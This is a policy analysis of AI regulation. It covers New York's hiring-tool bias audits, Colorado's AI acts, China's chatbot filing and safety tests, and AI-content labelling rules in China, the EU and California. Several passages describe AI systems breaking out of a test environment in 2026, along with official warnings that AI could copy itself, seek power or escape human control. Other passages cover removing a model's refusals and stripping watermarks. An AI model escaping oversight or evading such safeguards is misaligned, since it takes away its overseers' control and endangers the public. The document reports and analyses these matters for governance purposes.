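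The 95% of employers that posted no audit may not all have been breaking the law. An employer might post none because it doesn't use a covered tool, because it has decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or because it has an audit and is hiding it. Outsiders can't tell which, so researchers can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. That decision could be a success for the law if the tools were biased, or a loss if they were fairer than the managers who replaced them.

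Employers also have a good reason not to publish unfavorable audit results. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it under Title VII. A discrimination suit can cost far more than the fines under Local Law 144, which run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day and which Wright and colleagues put at no more than $547,500 a year. In a companion study, auditors described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This may be why only nine of the 386 ratios the students found were below 0.8.

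Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, later collected 116 audits published up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because an audit may report a dozen or more ratios and is included in the 53% if any one of them is below 0.8.

The audits were often poor. Some used test data instead of real applicants and generated the scores with a random-number function. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing, which can greatly change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8, and there are 20 more applicants of unknown sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would fall to 40 out of 120 and the ratio to 0.67. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1. Under the extreme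 assumption that the missing applicants were rejected in this way, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

The city has done little to find out who is breaking the law. Enforcement depends on complaints, and applicants who get no notice have no reason to complain. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. RiskTemplate's guide for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the department had found one. These are only possible breaches, probably because the auditors also had trouble working out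 which tools the law covers.

DCI Consulting reports in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCI sells bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. Catching more employers that lack audits would help, but it wouldn't show whether hiring has become fairer. Wright and colleagues think researchers can't answer that question while employers decide for themselves whether the law applies.

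### What an average can hide

Even an honest audit with complete data can miss discrimination. A company might use one tool to fill warehouse jobs and office jobs, with 100 men and 100 women applying for each. Suppose the tool selects 60 men and 30 women for the warehouse, and 30 men and 60 women for the office. Overall, it selects 90 of the 200 men and 90 of the 200 women, so the pooled impact ratio is 1, but within each kind of job the less favoured sex has a ratio of 0.5.

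New York's rules let auditors combine data from several employers, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection doesn't require the jobs to be the same type.

Bommasani and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They obtained records of 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The records came from pymetrics, a vendor that has applicants play online games and compares their play with that of an employer's current staff. Overall, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which does not indicate adverse impact. But when the researchers analyzed each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. This happened even though pymetrics tries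 to remove bias from each model it builds.

The study covers one vendor, and about 60% of applicants didn't state their race. It also can't show that any employer broke the law, because an employer might be able to justify its test. But it shows that a pooled ratio can look reassuring even when many of the jobs it covers would attract a regulator's attention.

The researchers recommend a separate ratio for each position. That would suit employers with thousands of applicants per job, as pymetrics' clients often had, but a ratio of 0.67 would mean very little at a firm with 40 applicants. Smaller employers may have to choose between an average that hides differences between jobs and separate figures that are mostly noise.

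The median rule has a similar weakness. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. The researchers work at Holistic AI, which sells bias audits, but simple arithmetic supports their point. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1. But if men hold the ten highest scores and the employer interviews only the top ten people, it interviews no women. A ratio calculated at the employer's real cut-off would reveal the gap.

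Some unfairness doesn't follow race or sex. Among people who applied for ten positions through pymetrics, 4% were not recommended for any, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Employers who buy from the same vendor may repeatedly reject the same people, and an impact ratio can't detect this unless those people happen to belong to the same group.

### Colorado's duty of care

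Colorado's 2024 act covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's job, education, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Developers and deployers of these systems had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, but they did not have to calculate a ratio.

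Reasonable care is a standard from negligence law, under which a court asks what a careful company would have done in the circumstances. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact at least once a year. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose and data, analyse whether it risked discriminating, and record what the company had done about it. The public wouldn't see the assessment, but the attorney general could demand it. A company that met these requirements would have a presumption in its favour if the attorney general sued.

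Under Local Law 144, an employer using the tool with the 0.67 ratio can publish the number and keep using the tool. In Colorado, the employer would have had to ask whether the model, the job requirements or the cut-off caused the ratio, and whether a careful employer would change any of them. The duty could therefore have covered choices that an audit does not examine. It also bound both the vendor and the employer, whereas New York's law binds only employers and the EU leaves most of the work on hiring tools to vendors.

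The drawback was that reasonable care is a vague standard, with no set formula like the one for an impact ratio. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* reports that businesses objected to how broad the risk-management and assessment duties were. Many also feared that lawyers would exploit ambiguities in the act to bring private suits, even though it gave individuals no right to sue, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

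Civil rights advocates have tended to want more scrutiny of these tools. Local Law 144 leaves out disability and age, so Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits cover more protected groups. They also recommend that a public agency keep all the audits in one place. From that point of view, Colorado's act had wide coverage, but it kept the most useful documents private and a rejected applicant couldn't enforce it.

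### How Colorado replaced its act

Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the act when he signed it in May 2024, and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They couldn't agree on revisions in the 2025 regular session, and in a special session that August they postponed the start to 30 June 2026.

Then x.AI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, challenged the act in federal court, and the Justice Department attacked one of its provisions on diversity. On 27 April 2026 the court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that x.AI's lawsuit could delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on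 Transparency*, 2026).

| | 2024 act (never in force) | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Notice that a company uses the technology | Yes | Yes |
| Correction of data and human review after a bad outcome | Yes | Yes, with review only as far as "commercially reasonable" |
| Private lawsuits under the act | No | No |

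The 2026 act covers a tool if its output is more than a trivial factor in a consequential decision and affects the outcome. The New York firm that gave its CV score a weight of 30% would probably be covered in Colorado. The employer must explain in plain language what part the tool played within 30 days of a rejection. If the applicant asks for a human review, the reviewer must have the power to change the decision, must look at the underlying evidence and must not simply defer to the score.

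These rights help applicants fix individual mistakes, such as a record that wrongly shows a two-year gap in employment. They do much less about disparate impact, which is a pattern across many people. A woman can learn that software gave her a low score but not that it gives most women low scores, and the act doesn't let her demand correction of the score itself. In New York, employers that comply publish audits showing the pattern, but the audits don't show what happened to her own application.

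### Who can enforce the duty

Only the attorney general could enforce the 2024 act. After the lawsuit began, Attorney General Phil Weiser said he wouldn't enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. If the legislature had left the act in place, companies would have had a legal duty of care on 30 June, but nobody would have enforced it. Allowing private lawsuits might have solved this, and court decisions would gradually have clarified what reasonable care meant. Such lawsuits would also have made the act's vagueness more expensive for businesses, which is presumably why so few of them supported the idea.

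Under the new act, the attorney general remains the only enforcer and must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. Companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly can lose this grace period. Although the law covers jobs, loans, housing and insurance across the state, the legislature set aside only $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need four-tenths of one extra employee.

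Older discrimination law may end up protecting applicants more than the duties in Colorado's act do. The act leaves existing rights to sue intact and requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers when a tool contributes to unlawful discrimination. A vendor also can't use its contract to make an employer pay for the vendor's own discriminatory acts if the employer used the tool as intended. These rules give vendors a financial reason to test their tools, although the act no longer requires testing. Discrimination law helps only if someone sues, however, and a plaintiff will need evidence about other applicants that the act doesn't require anyone to publish.

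From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many actions the office has brought and how many companies it has given time to correct a violation.

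## China's registration and pre-release testing of public AI services

Before offering a chatbot to the public in China, a company must test it, send the results to the government and wait for a filing number. Most of the tests concern what the chatbot says. They reflect the view that a service that can shape public opinion threatens social stability and the Communist Party's control of information. New York, by contrast, lets an employer keep using a hiring tool whatever its audit finds.

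### A news app without an editor

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, used state newspapers to trace the terms in China's first AI rules to the disputes that made officials care about them. Sheehan also spoke to people who advised on the drafting.

The term "algorithmic recommendation" traces back to Toutiao, a news app made by ByteDance, which later created TikTok. By 2016 Toutiao was the most popular news app in China, and an algorithm chose the stories for each reader. That December ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the company shouldn't try to teach users values and that Toutiao didn't need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, soon ran an editorial arguing that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more.

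Sheehan thinks the party worried most about who decided what people read, although Toutiao also had problems with vulgar content and misleading medical advertisements. Since 1949 the party had always been able to hold someone responsible for featuring a story, but at Toutiao nobody chose which stories to feature, and two neighbours could see quite different news. In April 2018 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Zhang apologised and promised to bring the algorithm into line with national values.

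### Face swaps and delivery riders

In February 2019 an internet user known as "Face Change Bro" made a deepfake that put one actress's face on another's body in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The video went viral, and two months later a subcommittee of the legislature proposed a civil code ban on such fabrications. That summer a face-swapping app called Zao topped the download charts, and within about two months the CAC issued a vague rule on fake video. It also had an industry alliance set up a committee to study deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. By December 2020 the party leadership had included both subjects in its list of legal reforms for the next five years.

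Companies tried to influence the rules. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and a large games business, had plans for AI-generated content, and in May 2020 its research institute proposed replacing the word "deepfake" with the more neutral "deep synthesis". The CAC adopted the term and defined it to include generated text and ordinary image editing. Tencent's proposal may therefore have led to both a more neutral name and a broader rule, though Sheehan couldn't establish how the term got into the draft.

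The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They require platforms to spread "positive energy", adjust lists of popular topics by hand, and let users switch recommendations off. The CAC and two ministries signed the rules on deep synthesis in November 2022. These require companies to review prompts and outputs and to label some synthetic content.

The recommendation rules also contain duties that have little to do with public opinion. One forbids unreasonable price discrimination, such as using an algorithm to charge a customer more based on data about them. Another protects workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* reported that delivery apps set such tight deadlines that riders ran red lights, and some died. The article drew on years of fieldwork by Chinese sociologists. Advisers on the rules told Sheehan that the article and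 the public anger it caused were the reason for the clause on workers.

The two big delivery companies loosened their deadlines, and one, Meituan, reported that its algorithm now made four estimates of the delivery time and used the longest. Anecdotal evidence suggests that conditions are still gruelling. The police have often detained riders who led strikes.

This history fits both explanations of where AI rules come from. The worries were specific, and some came from outside the government. But the CAC had already spent years policing online content, and it treated AI in much the same way.

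### The 2023 measures on generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC signed the deep synthesis rules. Those rules technically covered chatbots, but the CAC found them insufficient because it had written them with deepfakes in mind, according to *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023). In April 2023 the CAC proposed a new rule requiring both training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard no chatbot could reliably meet.

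The final measures came into force on 15 August 2023, after debate among scholars and companies. They call for companies to take effective steps to make answers more accurate, and exempt organisations that don't offer their systems to the public in mainland China. Sheehan calls the final version "significantly less restrictive" than the draft.

### From the trigger to a filing number

The filing duties in all three sets of rules apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity", meaning services that could influence what people think or bring them together to act. The phrase predates the AI rules, and in 2018 the CAC and the police ministry applied it to forums, chat groups, livestreams and similar services. It is broad enough to cover almost any general chatbot, and a company that isn't sure whether its service is covered has good reason to file.

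A company with its own chatbot then goes through three procedures:

1. **Algorithm filing.** The company enters the algorithm in a national registry, describes how it trained and uses it, and attaches a self-assessment of its security. The 2022 rules allow ten working days after launch for this. The public can see a shortened version.
2. **Security assessment.** The company, or a tester it hires, checks the training data, the model and the safeguards around it.
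3. **Generative AI filing.** The company submits the assessment through the local branch of the CAC. If the national office accepts it, the service gets a number, which the company must display with the model's name.

A company that only builds an app on someone else's filed model follows a shorter procedure, called registration, with the local branch. For example, a travel agency that connects its booking app to a filed chatbot would register.

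The first procedure is ordinary registration. The third works more like a licence, and a company that skips it may be ordered to suspend the service.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 apps had completed local registration, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Generative AI Services That Have Completed Filing* (2026). The 133 services added in September and October included three that run on phones and one designed to interact like a person. Yicai's *988 Generative AI Services Had Completed Filing by June 30* (2026) reported totals of 988 and 598 at the end of June. National filings therefore grew by 26% in four months, and local registrations by about 60%. The figures exclude rejected and abandoned applications, so they don't measure how hard it is to pass.

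### One chatbot through the test

The 2023 measures require a security assessment but give few details. The standards committee TC260 supplied the details in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, describes it as a supporting document for the measures. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025 and kept its main thresholds. The standard is officially a recommendation, but companies have little choice about following it because the regulator uses it for filing.

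The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), as the new standard is titled, lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including calls to overthrow the state, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information
- nine kinds of discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, sex, age or health
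- five commercial violations, such as copyright infringement and leaking trade secrets
- seven violations of people's rights, including defamation and invasion of privacy
- two failures of accuracy or usefulness in sensitive services such as medical advice

There are three main tests of the model's answers:

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers safe? | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checkers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
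| Does the model refuse what it should? | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer what it should? | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

A start-up that has trained its own model and wants to launch a general chatbot in China first checks its training data. If more than 5% of a sample from a website is illegal or "unhealthy", the start-up can't use that website. Staff then check at least 4,000 items of text by hand, and at least 96% must be free of such content.

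The start-up next writes its 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums take up 1,130 questions, and it can divide the remaining 870 as it likes. Human checkers read 1,000 answers and find a problem in 70, a pass rate of 93%. Software flags 85 of the 1,000 it checks, a pass rate of 91.5%. The model passes both checks, which must use its raw answers, before any filter removes the bad ones.

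In the refusal tests, the chatbot turns down 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse, such as a request for a leaflet calling on a province to break away. That is 97%, which is enough. But the chatbot is too cautious and fails because it also refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer (8%), such as how the National People's Congress works or what an ethnic minority's customs are.

This last test prevents companies from passing by avoiding politics altogether. The questions a chatbot must answer cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The start-up retrains the model and tests it again. The model now refuses 287 of the first 300 questions and 12 of the second set, so it passes and the company can submit its results.

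After launch, the provider must keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it weekly, employ people to monitor the service, and suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal content. It must also repeat the assessment after an important update to the model.

### What a pass can tell the regulator

China's rules are well suited to controlling content. They apply to services with an audience, the company responsible can retrain its model, and testing happens before the public sees any answers. The tests also measure what the regulator worries about. Whether the rules protect people depends on whether one shares that worry. A citizen who wants an honest account of a banned protest might regard the model's refusal to answer as the harm. Even the standard's clause on accuracy calls for answers to conform to "mainstream perception" as well as to scientific knowledge.

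The test has weaknesses even for its intended purpose. A company that writes its own questions can make them easy, although the regulator can use the same methods with its own questions. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, so companies influence the rules in China much as they do in European standards bodies.

The 90% mark also applies to all the risks together. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern age discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A chatbot could fail all of these and still score about 97.5% if its other answers were acceptable.

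The tests reveal much less about dangerous capabilities. Nothing in the list of 31 risks specifically concerns biological weapons, hacking or escape from human control. The entries on terrorism and national security would presumably cover an answer explaining how to spread a disease, but testers would be judging the answer the model gave. A model that knows almost no virology could therefore get the same score as one that knows a great deal but always refuses to discuss dangerous viruses. If someone removed the second model's refusals, which is easier when its developer has published the weights, only that model could help an attacker. To tell the two apart, a tester has to try to get the best possible help out of each.

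Question-and-answer tests are also poorly suited to AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Zhong Yan's commentary *Who Should Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026). The commentary argues that an AI's actions as a whole may be unsafe even if every sentence it produces is safe. An agent can combine hundreds of small, harmless-looking steps into something its designers never imagined.

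A Chinese laboratory wouldn't have to file a new model before running an internal test like the one in that accident, where the two models, one of them unreleased, had no public users. A company also doesn't have to file a model that it uses only for its own research or sells only abroad. The standard does require companies to separate the computers that train a model from those that run it, but the purpose is to prevent data leaks and improper access.

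Leaving out private systems makes sense if the danger is rumours, which can't spread without an audience, but a model that might steal a password or copy itself to another server may be most dangerous before release.

### Loss of control enters official texts

Chinese officials do write about this second kind of danger. In 2024, standards officials published the first AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that future AI might gather resources, copy itself and seek power. Version 2.0, from September 2025, gave the subject more space and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. It also warned that models could spread knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance, so companies have no legal duty to follow it.

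Qing Yuan (2026) warns in *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, published in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026, that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. According to the article, during an "intelligence explosion", usually understood as AI rapidly improving itself, AI could develop goals that people didn't intend and might even threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The blogger adds that some Chinese readers take the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" in the looser sense of an "intelligence burst".

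The warning is worth taking seriously because the party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to officials, and the journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026). Qing Yuan and Zhong Yan also use the same wording about building laws, monitoring and emergency systems so that AI always stays under human control. Both discuss a speech that Xi Jinping gave in July, and the shared wording suggests a common official line. But the warning about survival goes further than that wording, so it may be the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

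The same texts support a more political reading, in which China looks like the responsible power because AI is dangerous and the United States is careless. The sentence on survival is a small part of Qing Yuan's essay, which also attacks export controls and "small circles" of countries that bypass the United Nations. The essay presents the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as China's answer to the needs of poorer countries, and it doesn't propose slowing AI development. Zhong Yan blames the July accident on America's weak attention to safety.

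Other officials rank the dangers differently. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI risks that put threats to social stability, including deepfakes and influence operations, first and cyber threats second. Catherine Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (2026) that the essay didn't mention extinction. At the time, Beijing was dismissing American warnings as "fearmongering". In another column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Thorbecke writes that Beijing sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back.

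The two readings can both be true. A government can fear losing control of AI and still use that fear to criticise a rival, as governments did with nuclear weapons. Laws that burden Chinese developers would be better evidence of concern than essays, but China has few such laws so far.

Amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. It commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It sets no thresholds for developers and does not require them to test or withhold models. The same amendments raised fines for ordinary cybersecurity failures, and China has separate rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, but neither requires developers to check whether an unreleased model could escape their control.

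China may add more requirements. On 3 November 2026 the national planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. A life cycle would normally include training and internal testing, which the filing system leaves out. But in 2023 Sheehan was already expecting a national AI law, and Qing Yuan's essay recommends that governments leave industry room to experiment. The promise leaves open whether the new standards would bind developers, and who would check a model that has no public users.

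## Labels on AI-generated content in China, the EU and California

China's filing tests check a chatbot's answers before launch, but they do little about the pictures, voices and videos that people later make with AI. The Chinese government relies on labels for those. The EU and California have also adopted labels. Their laws combine marking, which puts a signal in a file for software to read, with labelling, which gives people a notice they can see or hear.

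### Rumour, deception and the value of a recording

In autumn 2024, clips that used AI to imitate the voice of Lei Jun, the head of the phone maker Xiaomi, spread across Chinese social media. In them, he seemed to grumble about traffic jams and holiday schedules and to swear at people. The clips drew more than 120 million views, according to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. At the next session of the national legislature, Lei complained that face-swapping and voice imitation had become a major area of illegal infringement.

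By then the CAC, China's internet regulator, had already published draft labelling rules. It issued the final measures in March 2025 with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator (Technology's Legal Edge, *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content*, 2025). The police ministry's role fits a concern about fraud and rumour, where the authorities want to find the person responsible as well as inform the audience.

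The EU is concerned about deception of the public in general. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list impersonation, misinformation, manipulation at scale, fraud, and damage to democratic processes and public trust among the risks. The Commission reasons that people can make informed decisions about content if they know where it comes from.

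California's legislators started with concerns about harm to particular victims. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), an analysis of the original bill, named deepfake pornography made without consent, scams and election disinformation. A year later, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) stressed that recordings can be "powerful evidence of the truth" but lose some of that value once anyone can fake them. Under the resulting plan, as a California Legislature analysis describes it, AI companies mark their content as fake, camera makers mark theirs as real, and large platforms show users both kinds of label.

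### How marks work and how they get lost

A visible label might be the letters "AI" in the corner of a picture or a spoken warning at the start of a recording. People can understand it without special software, but anyone can crop out the corner or cut the first few seconds. A notice that a platform displays beside a video is not included when a user saves the video.

**Metadata** are information stored in a file alongside the content, such as the date a photograph was taken. An AI generator can add a statement to the metadata that it made the file, but plain metadata are easy to delete or change. A digital signature makes changes detectable. The generator's software calculates a hash, a short number that changes if any of the content changes. It then signs the hash and the statement with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that neither has changed.

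The best-known system for labeling content with signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. The signature is hard to forge, but anyone can remove it by taking a screenshot, which creates a new file without the original metadata. Many platforms also strip metadata when they compress uploads.

**Watermarks** are harder to discard because they are part of the content. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a version for text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word from a list of likely ones. The scheme uses the previous word and a secret key to sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then nudges the model towards green. Readers notice nothing. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a detector with the key can count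 the green words, *g*, in a text of *T* words and calculate

*z = (g − T/2) ÷ √(T/4)*

A human text of 200 words should contain about 100 green words. If the detector finds 130, z is 4.2, and roughly one human text in 100,000 would score that high by chance. If a student then rewrites half of the text, the untouched half still has 65 green words and the rewritten half has about 50, so z falls to 2.1. About one human text in 60 would score that high, so a teacher who relied on the result would accuse some honest students. Short texts are also difficult to judge, since 13 green words out of 20 give a z of only 1.3.

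To watermark images, developers train one neural network to hide a faint pattern across the pixels and another to find it, even after someone compresses or resizes the image. A determined attacker can still remove the pattern by adding noise to the image and having another AI model redraw it. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues (2024) used this method to remove 93% to 99% of the watermarks made by one relatively resilient technique.

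With **fingerprinting**, the company leaves each file unchanged but keeps a record of everything its system generates, and checks suspicious files against that record. A simple method shrinks an image to 64 squares and writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for the others. A compressed copy might differ from the original in three of the 64 digits, while an unrelated picture would differ in about 32. Cropping can defeat this method because it moves everything into different squares. Some users will also dislike the company keeping a record of what they have made.

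Since each method fails in a different way, the EU's code of practice combines them. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, companies that sign the code add signed metadata and an invisible watermark, with fingerprinting or logging as an extra. IPTC notes that the code doesn't name C2PA but that no other technology meets its metadata criteria.

Chinese regulators chose visible labels and metadata to keep costs down. In Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, the official in charge explains that platforms differ in what they can afford, so the rules don't rely solely on complex watermarks. Regulators also saved money by having the metadata record only the most recent platform that distributed a file.

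### Who has to do what

| Law | Duty-holder and trigger | Duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures and standard GB 45438-2025 | Services that generate text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes | Add metadata, and visible or audible labels where people could be misled | September 2025 |
| | Platforms that distribute users' posts | Check for metadata and add notices | September 2025 |
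| | Users who publish AI-generated content | Declare it | September 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output and make it detectable | August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| | Deployers who make deepfakes, or publish AI text on matters of public interest | Label it visibly or audibly | August 2026 |
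| California AI Transparency Act | Providers of publicly accessible systems that generate images, audio or video | Mark the output and offer a free tool for checking it | August 2026 |
| | Platforms with over 2 million monthly users | Detect, show and preserve marks | January 2027 |
| | Websites that offer AI models for download | Don't knowingly offer systems that leave out the marks | January 2027 |
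| | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Mark real recordings by default on new devices | January 2028 |

California's original law, SB 942 of 2024, covered only systems with more than a million monthly users and required providers to offer users the option of a visible label. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the law's start by seven months and added the duties for platforms, download sites and device makers. SB 1000, in force since 30 September 2026, removed both the million-user threshold and the visible option, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. Until platforms start showing marks in January, Californians who want to know where a video came from have to use a tool to look for the hidden mark.

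SB 1000 also exempts minor changes such as cropping and colour correction. The exemption avoids a problem Meta had in 2024, when photographers complained that it labelled their real photographs "Made with AI" after small retouches. Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

The EU requires visible labels on deepfakes, a category the European Commission interprets broadly. A deepfake can show a person who doesn't exist, as long as such a person plausibly could. An AI-generated product photo counts if it makes the product look better than it is, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't, because nobody would believe it. Makers of films and obvious satire can disclose their deepfakes less intrusively. AI-generated text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, so newspapers can use AI to draft articles without telling readers.

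The penalties differ widely. The EU's maximum fines are the same as those for breaching its high-risk rules. California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. China's measures leave penalties to existing laws.

Signing the EU code is voluntary, but it makes compliance easier to prove. The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, among them Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its list doesn't include Midjourney, a popular image generator, or xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. The marking rules in Europe and California are similar partly because their drafters worked together. In Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the EU working group on marking credit the California act with an "instrumental role" in their rules.

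### One fake video under three laws

In a hypothetical case, a man asks a popular AI app to make a video of his city's mayor announcing that the tap water is poisoned. He downloads the video and posts it on a large social network as a joke, without mentioning AI.

**In China**, an app must put a visible label on an AI-generated video and information about the video's origin in its metadata. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require downloaded files to contain the visible label too. The accompanying standard sets details such as the size of the lettering and a minimum display time of two seconds. For audio, it allows the label to be a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. Users can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the app must first explain their responsibilities and keep a record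 of the request for at least six months.

When he uploads the video, the social network checks the metadata, finds the mark and tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. The man has broken the rules by not declaring this himself. If he had filmed his screen with another phone, the copy would have had no metadata. The network could then label the video "suspected" AI content if it noticed other traces, but the CAC official says detection isn't mandatory. It is also illegal to maliciously remove or hide a label, or to supply a tool for doing so, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* (2025).

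**In the EU**, the provider of the app marks the video, probably with both signed metadata and a watermark, and provides a means of detection. The man has no duty to label it, because the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The Commission gives deepfakes that individuals post on social media as an example. The social network isn't a deployer either, because it had no control over how he used the app. The Commission "strongly encourage[s]" platforms to preserve marks and help users detect them, but the AI Act doesn't require this. The EU's Digital Services Act lists labels for deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms may take against systemic risks.

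An advertising agency that made the same video to sell bottled water would be a deployer. It would have to label the video so that viewers noticed the label at first sight, and a line in its terms of use wouldn't be enough.

**In California**, the provider embeds a mark with its name, the system's version, the time and a unique identifier. Viewers can check the video with the provider's free tool, but only if they guess which of the many providers made it. From January 2027, the network will have to look for such marks, display what it finds and avoid knowingly removing them. The latest amendment, as given in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), limits this to data that follow widely adopted specifications, so a network wouldn't have to search for a watermark that only its maker can read, even if that is the only mark left after someone films a screen.

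The three laws protect the man's audience very differently. China's law binds everyone who handles the video, and California's will soon bind the large platforms. EU law places no duty on an ordinary person who posts a deepfake, which is how many hoaxes begin. This spares private citizens from fines for jokes. China's rules also make it easier for the authorities to trace a critic who uses satire.

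### Do companies mark content and do platforms show the marks?

Few image generators were ready for the EU's rules in early 2025. Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig of Maastricht University examined 50 widely used ones and found that 38% had adequate machine-readable marking and 18% visibly labelled deepfakes. Small companies often build their apps on another firm's model, so the Commission encourages the makers of those models to add marks that every app can use.

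Platforms also often failed to label AI-generated content. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to eight large platforms. The file had signed metadata identifying it as AI-generated. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice of this, in a description they had to open. In a larger test that year by Indicator, a publication about online deception, platforms labelled about 30% of more than 500 AI-generated images and videos.

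All of these companies could already have done more, and several had publicly promised to. Their record of voluntary action is a reason to make the duties binding and a baseline for measuring the new laws' effects. It also suggests that the EU's approach is weakest in its reliance on platforms, because even perfect marks on every video won't inform the public if platforms discard or ignore them.

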